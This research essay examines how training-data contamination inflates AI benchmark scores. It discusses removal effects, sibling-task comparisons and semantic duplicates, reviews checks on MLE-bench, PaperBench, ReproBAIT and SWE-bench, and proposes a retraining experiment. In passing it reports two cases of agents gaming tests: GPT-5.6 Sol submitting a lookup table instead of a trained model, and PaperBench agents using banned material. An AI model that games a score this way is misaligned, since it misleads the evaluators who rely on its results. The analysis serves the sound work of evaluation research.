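Here are invented medal rates for models trained with and without the notebook, assuming that no other document describes the winning solution.

| | With the notebook | Without it | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsong (target) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Siblings, on average | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
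| Difference | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Without the notebook, the models score 0.50 lower on the target. A method that also works elsewhere accounts for 0.32 of that loss, and the other 0.18 is specific to the birdsong answer. An evaluator who objects only to recalled answers would subtract the 0.18, lowering the score from 0.80 to 0.62. An evaluator who wants to know how the model would do without the notebook would subtract the full 0.50, lowering it to 0.30.

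The answer-specific effect of 0.18 counts only the medals that recall adds, so the share of attempts in which the agent recites the winning solution can be higher. Suppose that reciting always wins a medal, and that without reciting the agent wins 62% of the time, its rate on the siblings. To win 80% of the time, it would have to recite in about 47% of its attempts, and more than half of its medals would come from recitation. It would have won many of those medals anyway by using the method.

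Comparing two removal effects also takes more training runs than measuring one. In the earlier example, four runs on each side gave a removal effect with a standard error of about 0.07. Subtracting a second effect with an independent error of the same size gives a difference with a standard error of 0.10, so an estimate of 0.18 could easily be noise. With 16 runs on each side, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.05. Averaging over several siblings also reduces it.

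### When the siblings are a poor match

The subtraction works only if the method alone would help equally with the target and the siblings. The notebook's author developed her method on birdsong. She may explain how to cut birdsong into clips and which frequencies to keep, and an agent that learned this would gain more on birds than on frogs without reciting anything. If the method is worth 0.45 on the target and 0.32 on the siblings, only 0.05 of the target's loss is specific to the answer, but the estimate is still 0.18.

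Siblings can also be too similar. If the frog contest has the same best settings as the birdsong contest, remembering the winner's settings helps with both. Suppose that 0.10 of the siblings' 0.32 comes from remembered settings. The method then contributes only 0.22, and the true answer-specific effect is 0.28, so the estimate is too low.

Differences in difficulty cause a similar error. In the table, learning the method raises the siblings' medal rate from 0.30 to 0.62, which multiplies the odds of a medal by about 3.8. On an easy sibling, where models win a medal at a rate of 0.80 without the notebook, multiplying the odds by the same factor raises the rate only to about 0.94. The removal effect there is 0.14, and subtracting it from 0.50 gives 0.36 instead of 0.18. Researchers should therefore choose siblings on which models without the notebook score about as well as they do on the target.

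A sibling that doesn't need the method is no use, because its removal effect is zero and the whole 0.50 then looks like recall. Evaluators can guard against this by reading the agents' code to see whether successful attempts used pseudo-labelling.

Researchers could also test closeness with an injection experiment. They could write a second version of the notebook that teaches pseudo-labelling on the frog data, train some models on each version, and enter all of them in the birdsong competition. The difference in medal rates would estimate the answer-specific effect on the target itself. The estimate still assumes that both versions teach the method equally well, but the researchers control what goes into them.

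Bordt and Pawelczyk added mathematics problems to a model's training data and tested it only on new ones, so the whole gain came from something that carried over to new problems. The model found the shortest solution to a problem that takes 11 steps, one more than any solution in its training data.

By contrast, *MatheMagic* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that require the model to infer a rule from eight examples. The model did well on its training examples but largely failed on new examples of the same tasks. Under a sibling comparison, most of that gain would count as specific to the training items. Bordt and Pawelczyk used half a million worked solutions during pretraining, while the *MatheMagic* fine-tuning set had 2,500 groups of examples for each rule, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference in results.

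### What models draw on when they reason

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, by their effect on the answers of two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters (*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*). Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations.

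The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the reasoning questions, it appeared there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The ranked documents contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents weren't especially influential.

Documents that explain how to calculate a slope were influential instead. With the larger model, at least one was among the 100 most influential documents for every slope question. Some were mathematics exercises, and one was a JavaScript function. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for the others, whereas most factual questions had few influential documents in common. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from documents that carry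 out similar reasoning.

If that is right, removing the documents about slopes would lower scores on all slope questions by similar amounts, and a sibling comparison would show almost no answer-specific effect. A factual question, such as one about a mountain's height, may have no siblings, because nobody can work out the answer from a method.

Ruis and colleagues also found that single documents usually influenced the model less on reasoning questions than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in its answer. They infer that models draw on a more general set of documents when reasoning than when recalling facts. But with the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a slightly larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. The researchers suggest that this could be noise, or that a model has to read a fact many times to memorize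 it.

The researchers acknowledge a rival explanation, which is that the documents that matter most for reasoning may be rare ones missing from their sample. The 5 million documents they examined are a small part of the training data. They consider this explanation unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They checked their influence scores by retraining a fine-tuned model, and accuracy fell more when they removed the influential fine-tuning documents than when they removed random ones. But they did not repeat pretraining without the influential documents.

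Later studies mostly agree about the contrast between facts and reasoning. *Too Big to Think* (2025) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which memorization helped with knowledge-heavy tasks and generalization helped with reasoning. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, on material inside and outside that data. The results are percentages of correct answers for the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

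| | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the training data | 70–76 | 80–83 |
| Facts about later events | 33–34 | 44 |
| School mathematics problems from the training data | 80 | 90 |
| Test problems from the same collection | 74 | 88 |
| Newly written problems in the same style | 67 | 82 |

The unseen mathematics problems closely resemble the seen ones, so the gaps of 2 to 14 points roughly indicate how much the models gained from particular problems. The gap on the factual questions, which were multiple-choice, is around 40 points, but it is exaggerated because Ye and colleagues discarded every question about later events that any of the models could answer without seeing the options. They also removed nothing from the training data, and the newly written problems may be harder.

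*MathaMAGICal* provides the retraining that these studies lack, using models with 152 million parameters. The training data mixed web text with arithmetic in four forms: worked examples in the same layout as the test, the same kind of calculation in sentences, the same in code, and single sums. It included problems that multiply and then add. The test had 200 problems that add and then multiply, none of which appeared in training.

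One experiment started with a model that had begun to learn the task, removed one form of arithmetic at a time from the data for the rest of its training, and measured how many test problems the model solved.

| Removed | Solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The same amount of random data | 148 |
| Calculations in sentences | 144 |
| Calculations in code | 139 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Worked examples in the test's layout | 0 |

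Removing the worked examples eliminated everything the models would have learned, although none of the examples contained a test answer. This confirms that a large removal effect doesn't require recall. It also complicates the idea that models learn procedures. The training data still included the same kinds of calculation in sentences and code, but without examples in the right layout the models solved nothing. Perhaps they had learned a procedure and couldn't apply it in an unfamiliar layout, or perhaps most of what they learned was the layout. Much larger models may be better at transferring a procedure from one form to another.

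Removing the calculations in code had little effect, whereas Ruis and colleagues found that code was unusually influential for reasoning. The two results are compatible if code prepares a model to learn mathematics. After the same brief training in arithmetic, a smaller model pretrained on code solved 130 problems, compared with 26 for one pretrained on web text. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) also reports that code examples helped a fine-tuned Llama model with mathematics, though mathematics examples helped more.

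The retraining experiments also make it hard to say which document taught a model a method. The ranking of the same blocks of training text changed almost completely with a different random seed, batch size or optimizer (correlations below 0.1). Only the differences between the forms of arithmetic were stable. When many documents teach the same method, which of them matters most depends largely on incidental details of the training run.

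### Semantic duplicates and shallow generalization

A semantic duplicate carries the same content as a test item in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues apply the term to a training example if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, and they call training on such examples soft contamination. They searched for semantic duplicates in a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the later training data for Olmo 3, an open model. They used software to find the closest matches in meaning to each test item, then had a language model judge the matches.

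They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. Five standard filters combined would have removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates. Those five plus two designed for code would have removed 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. For example, one task is to flatten a nested list, and the matching training example is a function that does this. Any large collection of Python code contains such functions, and a person who learned from one would just be learning to program. The CodeForces figure depends more on the accuracy of the judge, which wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a manual check. With at least 100 candidates for each problem, that error rate could produce many false matches, so a stronger model rechecked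 the accepted pairs. The judge also missed many real duplicates, and Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds.

To measure the effect on scores, researchers split benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on both halves and on a related benchmark as a control. MuSR tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

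| Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

The unseen half of each benchmark is a set of sibling tasks. When the training data contains exact copies of MBPP problems, about 14 of the 17 points gained are specific to those problems, which looks like recall. On MuSR, none of the gain is specific to the problems in the training data, so under the sibling comparison, the whole gain would count as learning a method.

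But the MuSR gain didn't carry over to TrueDetective, another set of mystery stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. The model probably learned things that are true only of MuSR, such as how its stories are put together and which clues settle the question. Recitation can't explain the gain, because the model improved just as much on stories it had never read, and a general skill at reasoning about mysteries should have helped on TrueDetective too. An agent could similarly learn from old Kaggle notebooks how Kaggle organisers tend to design competitions, and so win more medals in contests it had never seen without getting better at research outside Kaggle.

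The evidence for shallow generalization is strongest on MuSR, but even there the control, TrueDetective, is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before fine-tuning, when guessing would give about 24%, so the stories may have been too hard for any improvement to show. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles didn't help, and about half of the test was already in Olmo 3's training data word for word, a problem its developers have since fixed. On MBPP, semantic duplicates helped more with the control, HumanEval, than with MBPP itself, the opposite of what shallow generalization would produce. Claude's solutions may also account for some of the gains, since a better teacher model led to larger gains.

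Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic amount of contamination. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary examples, and again with 500 of these replaced by semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, four per item. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones on the unseen half. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

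The researchers estimated a rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples for MBPP. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, and a long mystery story is likely to have far fewer duplicates than a simple Python task. The experiment shows that a modest share of duplicates can inflate scores on unseen items, but not that this has happened to MuSR scores in practice.

### Where to draw the line

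Given the pattern on MuSR, researchers also need a second set of distant siblings, which use the same method in a different setting. For pseudo-labelling, these might be hospital projects with a few labelled scans and many unlabelled ones. If the notebook raises the success rate on such projects from 0.30 to 0.36, then of the 0.50 lost on the birdsong competition, 0.18 is specific to the answer, 0.26 carries over only to similar competitions, and 0.06 carries over to other research. These figures are valid only if the distant siblings require the method as much as the target does.

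Defenders of the counterfactual definition can answer the original objection by saying that a graded measure like this one is useful even if there is no sharp line between recalling and learning. There may be no such line inside a model either. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models that had memorized wrong answers to two-step questions, which require identifying an intermediate person or thing to reach the answer. Erasing the intermediate result from a model's internal activations also made it much worse at giving the wrong answers it had memorized, so recall relied partly on the same steps as reasoning.

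The counter-reply is that the counterfactual doesn't determine which parts count as contamination, and people who accept the same measurements could disagree about this. Read strictly, the counterfactual definition counts all 0.50. Someone who objects to shallow generalization as well as recall would count 0.44. The correction based on planted test items treats spillover as generalization, so it would probably count only 0.18. Someone who thinks models may use any public knowledge would count nothing.

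Choosing a cut-off also takes judgment, and removing training documents can change a model's scores even when those documents have nothing to do with any test. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms improved their later performance on language, code and informal mathematics. Leaving that data out would lower many benchmark scores, but few people would call the data contamination.

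Spiesberger and colleagues raise a more practical doubt about the line. Developers may try to train on examples of every common task, so that models rarely face anything unfamiliar. If they succeed, shallow generalization may be good enough for most users. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid aim but say developers should state it openly. They also doubt that even complete skill at familiar kinds of task amounts to an ability to handle new ones. That difference matters more for a benchmark meant to show whether AI systems can do new research than it does for everyday coding.

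I think the counter-reply is correct, but it applies only to using the removal effect to decide what counts as contamination. Evaluators who disagree about whether the 0.26 is contamination can still agree on its size if they choose the sibling tasks before seeing the scores.

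## What ML research benchmarks have tested so far

Researchers have checked machine learning benchmarks for contamination by disguising the tasks, comparing agents' code with public solutions, keeping papers and code away from agents during the test, and prompting models to recite the answers. All of these checks use a finished model and leave its training data unchanged, so none of them measures a removal effect directly, though some come closer than others.

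### Familiar competitions and disguised ones

In 2024, Chan and colleagues checked whether OpenAI's GPT-4o scored higher on MLE-bench competitions that were more familiar to it. For each competition, they took the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are usually the winners' accounts of their methods. They measured familiarity as the average probability that GPT-4o's base model (the model straight out of pretraining) gave to each token in those texts. Familiarity did not correlate with the agent's score.

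The lack of correlation between GPT-4o's familiarity with a competition and its score doesn't rule out that reading about the competitions helped it. If GPT-4o had read the winners' posts for all 75 competitions and gained about the same from each, removing the posts from its training data would lower every score, but the correlation would still be zero. Difficulty could also hide an effect, since the most discussed competitions may be the hardest to win. The familiarity measure is crude too, because a model can assign high probabilities to a post in plain, predictable English without having read it.

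Chan and colleagues also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every reference to Kaggle and any text the agent didn't need. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of its attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the 95% interval for the difference (original minus rewritten) runs from about −2.2 to +2.4 points. At the upper end, recognising the competition would account for more than a quarter of the medals won with the original descriptions.

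Rewriting the competition descriptions roughly tests how GPT-4o would score if it didn't recognise the competition. It removes a cue but leaves the documents in the training data. In the birdsong example, a rewritten description would still ask for the species in each recording, and the agent would still find 3,000 labelled files and 20,000 unlabelled ones. If the model had learned from the winner's notebook to use pseudo-labelling on such data, the files alone could prompt it to do so. A large drop in score after rewriting would have shown that GPT-4o relied on recognition, but the absence of a drop doesn't show how much the notebook contributed.

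Two other observations from the same work suggest some memorization. The base model of GPT-4, an earlier model, could continue Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset for several rows when given the first few. This is one reason MLE-bench forbids agents to write predictions from their own knowledge and requires them to train a separate model. Chan and colleagues also tried to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro but gave up because the service kept blocking its output as recitation. The blocks suggest that some output matched existing text, but not that the text was a competition solution.

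They concluded that contamination had little effect on GPT-4o's results, but did not claim this would hold for later models. GPT-4o won so few medals that memorization can't have contributed many. Agents now win far more. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports that an agent running on the open-weight model GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5% of 30 MLE-bench competitions.

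### Comparing an agent's code with public solutions

Brilliantov and colleagues compared the code written by this agent, called Malena, with 1,350 human solutions to the same 30 competitions. They used Dolos, the plagiarism detector that MLE-bench also uses, but changed how it scores a match. The usual score divides the code that two files share by all the code in both. If an agent's 1,000-token program takes 500 tokens from a 10,000-token notebook, that score is about 5%. Brilliantov and colleagues instead used containment, the share of the smaller file that also appears in the larger one, which here is 50%.

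A check of 924,750 pairs of one agent file and one human file flagged none. It flagged a pair only if its containment and its longest shared run of code both exceeded the 95th percentile for pairs of human solutions.

For containment, the 95th percentile among human pairs was 14.3%. This is a lenient threshold because some human solutions share a lot of code, with containment of at least 45% in the top 1% of human pairs. Containment was at or below 2% in 99% of the agent's pairs. That figure is weaker evidence because only about 7% of the pairs compared two solutions to the same competition. But the check covered all of those pairs, so Malena almost certainly didn't copy long passages from these 1,350 solutions.

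Malena could still have remembered the winners' ideas. In a competition on detecting blindness, it used pseudo-labelling, the birdsong winner's method, with both GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, another open-weight model. None of the other agents in the analysis used it there. Brilliantov and colleagues call this independent rediscovery, meaning that neither run had seen the other. But both models had probably trained on much of the same web text, and the paper describes pseudo-labelling as a technique borrowed from the Kaggle community.

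The two programs also differed a good deal. The GLM 5.2 version gave the pseudo-labelled pictures a fifth of the weight of the labelled ones and repeated the process over several rounds, while the Kimi K3 version was simpler. A plagiarism detector could easily miss the method they share, or a method that a model remembered from a winner's post.

As a second check, Brilliantov and colleagues compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. For solutions to the same competition, one measure gave a median similarity of 0.77 between agent and human code, compared with 0.74 between human solutions. Copied work should appear among the most similar pairs, but at the 99th percentile the agent's code was less similar to human code than human solutions were to each other (0.92 compared with 0.97). General skill and remembered methods would both make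 the agent's typical program about as close to human solutions as they are to each other.

They also argue that a model that had memorized a solution should be able to write it out without inspecting the data first. The strongest models did much better when they could explore the files, run code and fix their mistakes. This is good evidence that they weren't recalling complete, working programs. But an agent that remembered only the winning idea would still have to write and debug the code, so we would expect the same improvement.

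A language model judging solutions can, in principle, recognise the same method in different code. In *MLE-STAR*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) present an agent that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and won medals in 63.6% of its attempts at 22 of the easier MLE-bench competitions. They acknowledge that the model may have trained on Kaggle discussions of these competitions, and report that a language-model judge found the agent's solutions "sufficiently novel" compared with those discussions.

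A novel solution can still depend on a training document. An agent might combine one remembered trick with ten new details, and the judge could fairly call the result novel even if the agent would not have won a medal without the trick.

MLE-STAR begins each task by searching the web for suitable models and example code. Deleting a document from the training data might not change such an agent's score, because the agent could find the same method online. To estimate how much the score depends on published solutions, an evaluator would have to remove them from both the training data and the search results.

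Nam and colleagues added the search because language models often chose outdated methods on their own. For instance, models proposed logistic regression, a simple statistical method, for a competition on detecting toxic comments. A model that remembered the winning solution would be unlikely to start with logistic regression, so this is mild evidence that models of that time weren't recalling winning solutions.

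### Withholding papers and code during the test

Starace and colleagues enforced PaperBench's ban on original code and known replications by listing banned websites for each paper. After each run, a program searched the agent's logs for those addresses, and a person reviewed the matches. The researchers found that agents had used banned material in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs zero.

This estimates how an agent would score if it couldn't open the code during the test, but a model trained on the code could use it without visiting the website.

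*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested four models on rebuilding three AI tools used in biology. Each agent had training data, one GPU and 12 hours, but no access to the open internet. In half of the runs the agent also had the tool's full paper, and in the other half it had only the abstract. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's. Each model made three attempts at each tool in each condition, for a total of 72 runs.

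One of the tools, ProteinMPNN, dates from 2022 and designs amino-acid sequences that should fold into a given protein structure. The table shows its average score across the four models. Two cells are empty, and filling them would require different models.

| Training data | Full paper during the test | Abstract only |
|---|---|---|
| Probably includes the ProteinMPNN paper and code | 92.2% | 84.5% |
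| Includes neither | Not measured | Not measured |

Muthupandiyan and colleagues measured a 7.7-point difference along the top row, but the removal effect is the difference down a column. A small difference along the top row could mean that the models remembered the paper and hardly needed to read it again, or that a competent agent can build such a tool from the abstract. The removal effect would be under 5 points if the missing figure in the right-hand column were 80%, and over 34 points if it were 50%.

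To look for signs of recall, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and flag implementation details that the agent could not have got from the material supplied. It flagged 7 of the 72 runs as clear evidence of recall and 17 as suggestive. All 7 clear cases and 10 of the suggestive ones involved ProteinMPNN, so 17 of the 24 runs on that tool were flagged. This is consistent with ProteinMPNN being the oldest and most widely copied of the three tools. The other seven flagged runs all came from one model, Qwen3.8-2.4T.

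The judge was weaker than some of the models it checked and probably made mistakes. It was supposed to ignore anything in the supplied paper, yet it flagged 14 of the 36 runs that had the paper and 10 of the 36 that did not.

The flags don't show how much recall helped. The table gives the ProteinMPNN results for agents that had only the abstract. Its last column gives the average share of the agent's code that exactly matched the original in stretches of at least 25 tokens.

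| Model | Runs flagged | Average score | Code matching the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 of 3 | 101.0% | 6.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 2 of 3 | 87.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 3 | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2 of 3 | 67.9% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5 had the most flags, the most matching code and the highest score. But Qwen3.8-2.4T scored almost 20 points lower than Kimi K3 with the same number of flags, and GPT-5.6 Sol came third with no flags. With only four models, differences in general ability could easily hide any benefit from recall.

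A control run gives a better estimate of what recitation alone could achieve. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran the original ProteinMPNN training code for 12 hours on the same kind of GPU, the resulting model reached 89% of the published performance. An agent that recited the code perfectly and ran it unchanged would therefore score about 89%. Claude Opus 5 scored above 99% in all six of its attempts, so it must have done more than recite. It may have started from remembered details and adapted them to the short time limit.

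Another tool, which designs molecules, is a commercial product whose code has never been public, so the models are unlikely to have trained on it. Given only the paper's abstract, all four models matched the tool's published performance, with scores from 99.5% to 101.8%. Recall of the original code can't explain this result, although the models may have read the paper. The task was also easy, because the score depends on the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid, and the original tool already reaches 97.5%.

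For the third tool, RFdiffusion3, the task was to train a model that generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100%, but it submitted a lookup table of known structures instead. Removing documents from GPT-5.6 Sol's training data wouldn't reveal this kind of score inflation, because the data supplied for the task included tens of thousands of known structures.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues describe the evidence of memorization in ProteinMPNN as moderate. They acknowledge that their results "do not fully establish how much of this performance is attributable to memorisation".

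### Prompting models to recite the answer

The closest case from ordinary software engineering is SWE-bench Verified, the set of old bugs that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to contamination and to the many tests that reject correct solutions. Engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of those 138.

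To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task and the human-written fix, and GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of them. A judge model rated each answer, and another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced details of the problem and the exact change to the code. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

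Recitation like this is strong evidence that a document was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the model needed the document to solve the task. In the GPT-5.2 example, a login function queries a database even when there is no username. The fix that the model recited makes the function stop early if the username or password is missing. Most programmers could write that fix from the description of the problem, so the removal effect for this task may be zero.

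The flawed tests provide better evidence that a model's score depends on particular training documents. Some of them check for a detail that the task description never mentions, such as a specific function name. A model that had never seen the fix or anything written about it would have to guess the name, so its pass rate should be close to zero. For these tasks, we don't have to retrain a model to estimate how it would score if it hadn't seen those documents.

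GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which isn't explicitly specified in the task description. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of Django, the web software used in the task. If the target documents are all those that mention the parameter, the removal effect on this task is probably close to the model's whole pass rate, though a model can sometimes guess a name from the surrounding code. Kaggle competitions rarely provide this kind of evidence, because any method that predicts well enough earns a medal.

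OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass.

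MLE-bench has faults of this kind too. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four of the 30 competitions they used before comparing Malena with other agents. In three of the four, the files given to the agent contained the test answers or data that revealed them. An agent could use those answers to win a medal even if its training data included nothing about the competition.

### An experiment that would measure the removal effect

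None of these checks compares a model trained on a research solution with one trained without it. The following design would, and a well-funded research group could afford it.

The researchers would start from a partly trained open model whose developers publish its training data, such as Olmo 3. They could then continue training on the same mix of text and search the published data for anything close to the new competitions. The model must be good enough to win sometimes. A model of about 30 billion parameters may be large enough, since Brilliantov and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B could solve some MLE-bench competitions.

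The researchers would prepare 12 groups of four unpublished competitions. Each group would have a target competition, two close siblings and one distant sibling. A human team would find a strong solution to each target. Medals require a large field of human entrants, which these competitions would lack, so the researchers would set a pass mark for each competition in advance. They would also check the files for leaked answers.

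In a trial run before any training, researchers would give the model each write-up in its prompt. If the model still can't pass the target, it can't use the solution, and the removal effect would be zero even if it had memorized the text perfectly. Competitions that the model always passes without the write-up wouldn't be useful either.

For each target, the researchers would write about ten documents to plant: a notebook, a blog post and several reworded versions. Ten is a sensible starting number because if ten have no effect, a single one is unlikely to have any. If they do, a later round could use only one.

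The researchers would randomly divide the 12 groups into two halves and train models in pairs. One model in each pair would get the write-ups for one half, and the other model would get the rest. Every competition would then have models trained with and without its solution, and both models in a pair would train on about the same amount of added text. The researchers would train four pairs with different random seeds, for a total of eight models. All eight would then need the same later training in coding and tool use, because later training can bring back an advantage that seemed to have disappeared.

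The number of agent runs follows from these choices.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Competitions (12 groups of four) | 48 |
| Trained models | 8 |
| Attempts by each model at each competition | 4 |
| Agent runs in total | 1,536 |

With a six-hour limit per attempt, the agents would need about 9,200 GPU-hours. That is about five passes through MLE-bench, which Chan and colleagues put at 1,800 GPU-hours each. The limit would reduce performance somewhat, but most of the improvement in Brilliantov and colleagues' runs came within the first five to ten hours.

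Training would cost more. If each of the eight models trained on another 25 billion tokens, as in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, they would train on 200 billion in total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so eight models with 30 billion parameters each would need 3.6 × 10²² operations altogether. That would take about 80,000 GPU-hours on A100s running at 40% of their top speed. At the $24 to $85 per GPU per day that Brilliantov and colleagues quote, it would cost between $80,000 and $285,000, excluding the later training and running the models during the test.

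The results would be precise enough to detect large and medium effects. Suppose pass rates are near 50%, where chance matters most, and vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the earlier birdsong example. The average removal effect on the 12 targets would then have a standard error of about 0.055. The answer-specific effect, which subtracts the average effect on the close siblings, would have a standard error of about 0.07. An answer-specific effect of 0.18 would probably be detectable, but one of 0.05 would not. These figures apply to the 12 groups in the experiment, and other competitions could give different results.

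The hardest part might be finding 48 suitable datasets that nobody has written about. Laboratories, hospitals and companies hold unpublished data, but someone would have to turn it into fair competitions and keep the solutions private until the experiment ended. The result would apply directly only to models of about this size. Larger models tend to learn more from the same few copies, so they could gain more from a write-up.

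The experiment could still help evaluators judge larger models. The researchers could run all the quicker checks (the familiarity measure, the rewritten descriptions, the code comparison and the judge's flags) on the same eight models and compare each result with the measured effect of removing the write-ups. If code comparison found nothing while the write-ups were raising pass rates by 0.40, evaluators would know not to rely on it. If the judge's flags rose and fell with the removal effect, evaluators could trust them more on models that are too expensive to retrain.
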